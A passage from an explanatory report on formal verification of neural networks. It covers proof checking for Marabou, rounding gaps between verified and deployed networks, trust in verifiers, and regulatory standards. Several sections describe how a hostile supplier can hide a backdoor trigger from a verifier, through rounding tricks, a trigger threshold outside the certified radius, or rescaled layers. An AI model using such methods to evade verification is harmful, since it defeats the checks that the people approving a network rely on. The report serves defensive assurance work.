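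Checking time rises quickly with network size. The digit classifier's proofs contained fewer lists than those for ACAS Xu, but checking one took 27 minutes on average before the reduction, longer than Marabou took to find the proof. Each list takes longer to check because it combines far more equations, and the equations are longer. These times are for the C++ checker. If exact arithmetic slowed the check by a factor of hundreds, as it did on the small networks, checking even a reduced proof would take more than a day.

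The largest network in the study is the digit classifier, which has 1,750 ReLUs. The study included every benchmark from the verification competition that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. MIPVerify, which supplies no proofs, handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs in 2017.

Better engineering will not remove the basic difficulty that proofs can be very long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always found short proofs would settle a major open question in computer science, whether the classes NP and coNP are equal, and it may not exist.

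A verifier can also use proofs to narrow its own search. If the contradiction at one leaf depends only on neuron 3 being on and neuron 7 being off, the verifier can skip every other part of the search with that combination. *PICID* (2025) uses Marabou-style proofs to learn such combinations. If this makes verifiers faster, developers will have a reason to record proofs even when users don't ask for them.

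### Verifiers that run on graphics processors

The fastest verifiers don't solve a linear problem at each leaf. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition again in 2026, uses linear bounds instead. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics processor can compute these bounds for tens of thousands of parts of the search at once.

A verifier's bounds could still serve as evidence. To bound a ReLU from below, the verifier uses a line αz, since max(z, 0) ≥ αz for every slope α between 0 and 1. It adjusts the slopes to tighten the bound. If it recorded the slopes for each part of the problem, along with the multipliers it attaches to the splits, a checker could recompute the bound in exact arithmetic. A badly chosen slope in that range would loosen the bound, but the bound would still hold.

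But these proofs can be large. For a network with 10,000 ReLUs and a search with a million parts, storing one 32-bit slope per neuron for each part takes 40 gigabytes. The verifier could store less by reusing slopes across parts, but the bounds would be looser. The checker would also have to repeat a calculation that is fast only because a graphics processor does it in rounded arithmetic.

*TorchLean* (2026), a project that defines neural networks inside the proof assistant Lean, treats outside verifiers as untrusted and uses a small program to check the bounds and certificates they export. The check uses the same definition of the network as the rest of the project. Its developers are still rebuilding the full optimisation and search of α,β-CROWN inside Lean. Isac and colleagues want to extend Marabou's proofs to bound propagation and expect this to be harder than their work so far, because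 the proof must then justify the linear bounds on each activation function. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees will soon face the same lack of checkable proofs.

The competition gives developers little reason to produce proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 rules still award full points without one. Marabou was not among the 13 tools listed. One entrant, ACT, has a less demanding safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with its own bounds. A value outside the bounds exposes a bug, but this check cannot show that a certificate is true.

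### What the user still has to trust

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to be true. A checked proof removes the verifier's search from the trusted base, but the parts in this table remain.

| Part | How an error could produce a false certificate |
|---|---|
| Network file and its conversion into equations | The converter misreads a layer, so the proof concerns a different network |
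| Property as encoded | A sign or a limit is wrong, or one of the wrong classes is missing |
| Simplification before the proof starts | It removes a neuron that can affect the output |
| Checker | It accepts a leaf whose total is not negative |
| Proof assistant | It accepts a false theorem about the checker |
| Compiler and hardware | The running checker differs from the one in the theorem |

These parts carry different risks. A fault in the checker, the proof assistant or the compiler does harm only if the verifier also makes a mistake and the fault lets it through. Users can reduce this risk further by running two checkers written by different people. Checking the proof doesn't protect against an error in the network's equations or in the property, because the verifier and the checker both work from the same wrong statement, and the proof of that statement can still be valid.

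The conversion can give the checker a slightly different network. For example, a 32-bit weight entered as 0.1 is stored as about 0.1000000015, and the converter might write it out as 0.1. The difference is harmless for most certificates, but it could matter for one with a margin of 10^-7.

A simpler error is to leave part of the property unproved. Isac and colleagues divided each robustness question for their digit classifier into nine, one for each wrong class, so someone has to confirm that all nine proofs exist. Doing so would have exposed the error in the verifier that kept only the result of its last check, because that verifier could not have produced a valid proof for a class that the network can be made to output.

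Ladner and colleagues describe a recent improvement to the format the competition uses for writing down properties. The old format had no precise definition and no standard program for reading it, so each team wrote its own reader and the tools differed in what they accepted. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the regular track was available in the new format, although some tools fell back on the old one when they encountered something they didn't recognize. A shared reader should prevent many misreadings, but a bug in it would affect every tool that uses it, and the competition could not detect the error by comparing those tools' answers.

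The theorem of Desmartin and colleagues currently starts from the equations. They plan to extend it to cover the network and the property as an engineer would write them, with a verified translation between that form and the equations.

### A valid proof and a faulty network

Every equation in these proofs is exact. The proof for the toy network assumes that s equals x₁ + x₂, but the deployed network rounds the sum. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical network and that modelling a particular implementation is still a challenge for the field.

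In exact arithmetic, the Order2 network's backdoor stays off, so for inputs where the original network is robust, there is a valid proof that the backdoored one is robust too. The Imandra checker would be right to accept that proof, although the backdoor switched on in one of the environments that Szász and colleagues tested. Checking the proof in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof does not account for the rounding that happens when the network runs.

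A Farkas proof could be adapted to cover rounding. Suppose the deployed network can miss equation i by at most Eᵢ, and the proof gives that equation the multiplier wᵢ. The leaf still proves a contradiction if

largest value + |w₁|E₁ + |w₂|E₂ + … < 0,

as long as the limits and lemmas also allow for rounding. In the toy network the largest value is −1 and the errors are around 10^-7, so the proof would survive easily. For the Order3 network the allowance calculated earlier is so large that the proof would rightly fail.

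The error limits Eᵢ would then be part of the trusted base, unless they came with their own proof, such as the one Murray wrote in Rocq for his certifier.

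## What a certificate is worth to someone who relies on it

Researchers disagree about how much false certificates matter in practice. Szász and colleagues hold that a verifier fails its purpose if it does not guarantee the safety of the deployed network. Others who build and test verifiers doubt that the bugs often do harm. How much a false certificate matters depends largely on who relies on it. A developer may be checking a network trained in good faith, an operator may have to accept inputs from hostile strangers, and an authority may have to approve a network from a supplier it does not trust.

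### The debate at Dagstuhl

Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London worked on proving programs correct for 12 years before he turned to fuzzing, the random testing of software. In an essay about that change, Donaldson (2026) says there is a strong case for treating verification tools as critical software, because a defect in one can undermine the guarantees the tool is supposed to give. He adds in a footnote that he is "not fully sold" on how dangerous these bugs are, and refers to a June 2025 debate at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science seminar centre.

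Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues summarise that debate in *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*. John Regehr of the University of Utah argued for fuzzing tools that check ordinary programs, to find rare bugs in them before users do, and Donaldson argued against it.

The opponents' main argument was that five things must happen together before a verifier's bug causes a severe failure. The verifier has a bug, the user's program has one too, the first bug hides the second, tests and reviews miss it, and the hidden bug does serious harm. If each had an independent chance of one in ten, all five would happen together in one in 100,000 cases. The opponents also asked why verifiers deserve special attention when specifications, libraries and compilers have bugs as well. Donaldson's own work supports that point. After his team built a verifier for programs on graphics processors, audiences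 often asked whether they could trust the compiler. His team later found bugs with every graphics processor and driver they tested.

However, one fault in a verifier can affect many programs at once. As engineers replace testing with verification, they also lose a check that might have caught the error. Nobody can predict which rare bugs will affect users.

Several talks at the seminar suggested that the first of the five conditions is easily met. One team found 24 faults in eight mature program analysers, 16 of which could make a tool miss a real violation. Another found 25 new bugs in three logic solvers, including cvc5. Isac and colleagues used cvc5 to confirm the proof steps that Marabou's checker had rejected, but nothing suggests that the bugs affected those confirmations.

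Multiplying small probabilities is only justified if the five conditions are unrelated, and a hostile supplier can arrange them.

| Condition | Network trained in good faith | Network from a hostile supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has a bug or ignores rounding | Likely | Likely, and the supplier can search for the fault |
| The network violates the property | Sometimes | By design |
| The verifier's fault hides the violation | Usually by coincidence | By design |
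| Other checks miss the violation | Depends on the tests | The supplier chooses a rare trigger |
| The violation does serious harm | Sometimes | That is the purpose |

### A developer checking an honest network

For a developer, ordinary bugs are a bigger threat than rounding. Murray searched ordinary images and found no false certificates at useful radii, whereas the average pooling bug and the tool that kept only its last result could affect any network with the relevant layer or settings. Such bugs also weaken the argument from coincidence, because a verifier that computes wrong limits for a layer does so in every network that contains that layer, and so may hide many violations.

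The developer has good defences against a wrong certificate, because a network built in good faith is not designed to evade them. Attacking the network directly takes little effort, and a second verifier that shares no code with the first would probably expose a gross error in either.

False counterexamples are easy to refute, but they matter because the same bug can also produce a false proof. Donaldson's team tests the commercial programs that chip designers use to confirm that a circuit matches its specification. When such a program wrongly rejects a correct design, it often reports the incorrect value it derived for the design's output. The team could often then get a false proof by asking the program to prove that the design computes this value.

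The same trick should work on a network verifier. The toy network outputs −4 at (2, 2). Suppose a faulty verifier calculates −5.2 and reports a violation there. Running the network shows that the report is wrong. But if the developer then asks whether y < −5 holds on the region containing only (2, 2), a verifier that repeats its mistake will certify this false claim. A developer who sees a false counterexample should therefore also doubt the verifier's certificates.

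Training can make a certificate less reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that current methods of training for robustness often borrow from verification, so training improves the same kind of bound that the verifier later checks. Training could then settle on a network whose bounds look good because the verifier miscalculates them. No published case shows this happening by itself, though Tobler and colleagues fooled a certifier in this way by rescaling just two layers. Using a different verifier for the final check would reduce the risk.

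### An operator facing hostile inputs

An operator who trusts the network may still have to accept inputs from anyone. For that operator, the failures that matter are those where an attacker chooses the image, such as the darkened digits and the radii that round up.

It is not obvious what an attacker gains from a false certificate, because an attacker who can submit any image can usually submit one that the network gets wrong. A false certificate helps only if the operator acts on certificates, for instance by accepting certified images automatically and sending the rest to a person. In such a system, the flaw that certified any radius when all scores were equal would let a meaningless image past the human check. But local robustness does not mean that the class is right, so the attacker could also look for a misclassified image with a large margin, which a sound verifier would certify too.

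A certificate is worth more when its region is fixed in advance. The ACAS Xu properties cover every position and speed of the other aircraft within stated ranges, so a hostile pilot cannot choose the region. The pilot would have to find a case within those ranges where the deployed network violates the property. If the verifier is correct for the real-valued network, such a case can exist only where the margin is no larger than the deployed network's rounding error.

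Operators are also better placed than most to fix the problem, because they control the machine. The published rounding failures are a real concern for them, but they can address it fairly easily by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, where Murray's check for rounding error ruled out no certificates, and by keeping other customers' programs off the same graphics card.

### An authority that does not trust the supplier

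Szász and colleagues' view is strongest when the supplier is hostile. They argue that an attacker who knows enough about the deployment environment can hide harmful behaviour from a verifier that ignores that environment. Suppliers often know this much, because they may deliver the software and recommend the hardware along with the network. The digit classifier of Zombori and colleagues and the networks with detector neurons both show that a supplier can deliberately exploit a verifier's errors.

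A hostile supplier often doesn't need to fool the verifier. The backdoor in the digit classifier switches on when the corner pixel exceeds 0.05, which lies inside the certified radius of 0.1, so a sound verifier would find it. If the supplier raised the threshold to 0.2, no image within 0.1 of a test image could trigger the backdoor. A flawless verifier would then correctly certify about 95% of the test images, but anyone could still change the classification by setting the corner pixel to 0.3.

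Local robustness around a set of test images cannot rule out a backdoor, however carefully the verifier rounds, because it covers only inputs near those images. An attacker needs numerical tricks to hide a backdoor only if the property covers every input the system may receive. The ACAS Xu properties come closer to that. An authority should worry first about which property it asks for and who chose the reference images, and then about the verifier's arithmetic. It can also reject networks with enormous weights, which would stop the attacks that depend on them.

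### From a verified model to a running system

Even an honest supplier with a sound verifier has to connect the certificate to a working product. Lucas Cordeiro and ten colleagues, including developers of Marabou, PyRAT, NNV and ESBMC, describe the obstacles in the programming-language paper mentioned above. They list five features that verification needs and say that no existing tool has all of them, and in their comparison α,β-CROWN has none.

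| Missing feature | What can go wrong without it | Tools with a partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a precise meaning | The engineer and the verifier read the same file differently | Vehicle, CAISAR, CBMC, ESBMC |
| A bridge over the "embedding gap" | The property concerns the network's input numbers, while the engineer cares about speeds, distances or photographs | Vehicle |
| A bridge over the "implementation gap" | The running program differs from the model that the verifier analysed | CAISAR, Marabou, CBMC, ESBMC, two tools for quantised networks |
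| Proof certificates | The user has to trust the verifier | Marabou, CBMC |
| A link to training | Training aims at a slightly different property from the one that the verifier checks | Vehicle |

Vehicle and CAISAR are languages that let engineers state properties more naturally than the competition's format does. They are needed partly because the usual files are vague. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, whose documentation has described convolution in one line, as an operation that takes an input and a filter and produces an output. Two programs can both fit that description and compute different things.

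The embedding gap arises because a network takes only lists of numbers as input. Suppose one input means "no" when it is 0 and "yes" when it is 1. Verifiers usually allow every value in between, because checking the two cases separately is slow. A counterexample at 0.97 would then match no real input. Scaling can also make a true certificate look stronger than it is. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 before passing them to the network, a certified radius of 0.1 on the network's input is only 0.025 on the photograph.

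Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof that a whole program is safe into three steps. The first is to prove that the network has a property. The second is to prove that the property still means what it should after the conversions on either side of the network. The third is to prove that the rest of the program is safe with any component that has this property. Neural network verifiers do only the first step.

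The implementation gap includes the rounding and ordering problems from earlier sections, as well as programmers' deliberate changes. For example, softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by the total. For scores of 100 and 99, the exponentials are too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so a direct calculation divides infinity by infinity. Good code first subtracts 100 from both scores, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, and gets shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The ONNX file does not record which version the library uses. Some software also merges layers as it loads the network.

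Rounding may be a small part of the mismatch in a real product. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured 6% difference in accuracy between devices when the comparison includes camera noise and image processing. A bound on a neuron's rounding error does not cover differences from those sources.

Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer a single programming language for training, specifying and running networks, in which a data type can carry a property that the compiler checks. A program that used 32-bit numbers where the specification demands exact real arithmetic would fail to compile. The language could not call today's fast numerical libraries unless somebody verified them first. They admit that it would be very hard to build and that existing tools have a large head start. In the nearer term, they aim to keep those tools and describe precisely what each one accepts and guarantees, ideally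 with a proof. Their own table shows that this second plan leaves open the implementation gap, which Szász and colleagues exploit.

### What standards and regulators ask for

An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), already sets out a method for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, meaning mathematical proof techniques. According to its abstract, the 23-page document focuses on how to select, apply and manage these methods. The abstract mentions neither floating-point arithmetic nor the reliability of the tools.

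European aviation guidance is more specific about where proofs fit. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, examines formal methods as part of "learning assurance", the agency's term for evidence that a learned component is fit for use. The proofs would help to show that the learning algorithm and the trained model are stable. In a later research project on approving machine learning, EASA chose ACAS Xu for drones as one of three test cases and described formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. EASA's guidance also treats converting a trained model for the aircraft's computer as a separate step that needs its own verification. Rounding error should be considered at that step, but a general requirement to check the converted model does not by itself call for a bound on the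 error.

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, does set rules for the tools themselves. A tool that could introduce an error into the aircraft's software must meet the strictest requirements. A tool that could only fail to detect an error has lighter requirements, but these can become stricter if the applicant uses its results to skip other checks. This matches the fourth condition in the Dagstuhl debate, since a verifier's mistake matters more when nothing else would catch it.

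A companion document, DO-333, lets applicants use formal methods as evidence, and DO-330 explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its role. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that formal tools had rarely been qualified, so the agency paid for a study of whether they could be. In it, Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt examined soundness problems in three categories of tool and simulated the qualification of two existing tool sets. They also looked at ways to reduce the risk when one tool depends on another, as network verifiers do when they call Gurobi.

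Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated an easier route in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), in which the verification tool writes out a proof and the applicant qualifies only the program that checks it. The work on Marabou's proofs could support this approach for small ReLU networks. For a verifier that produces no proofs, an applicant would have to qualify the whole program, including any closed commercial solver inside it.

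Qualification would catch some but not all of the failures described in earlier sections. It shows that a tool meets its stated requirements. If those requirements cover only the real-valued network, a qualified verifier could correctly certify the Order2 network despite its backdoor.

### Advanced AI

Some researchers want machine-checked guarantees for much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof certificate others can audit, so that nobody would have to trust the AI system that found the proof. Donaldson makes the same argument for proofs written by language models. The British research agency ARIA, which funds such work, says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Critics mostly accept that a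 checker can be reliable. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols, so it cannot show that the model of the world is accurate. Donaldson also warns that a checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

Size is another obstacle. Kaulen and colleagues list four teams that entered the VGG16 benchmark in the 2025 verification competition. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million weights and biases and is probably one of the largest networks the competition has used. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not publish the models' sizes.

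The comparison makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because benchmarks can include problems that verifiers fail to solve, and some of the VGG16 questions let only a few pixels change. A property that people care about in a language model would cover an enormous number of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. It is also unclear how to write "gives no dangerous advice" as a condition on the network's output numbers, the form current verifiers need.

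Rounding error also grows with network size. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, computes many sums of 16,384 products. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, the error bound for such a sum, whatever the order of addition, is about 0.1% of the sum of its terms' absolute values. These bounds would compound through more than 100 layers, so a worst-case bound on the final scores would almost certainly be useless.

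Donaldson's current project, Keystone, has the more limited aim of proving that the software serving a language model computes the function defined by the model's weights. He and his colleagues want to use AI to help write the proofs. He is concerned about attacks that shut a service down and faults that expose one customer's queries to another. A proof of this kind would help close the implementation gap, but it would not show that the model's answers are safe. It would also have to deal with rounding. Fast servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix can change the order of additions and therefore the rounded result. The specification would have to state how much the computed scores may differ from the exact ones, or define the function in rounded arithmetic.
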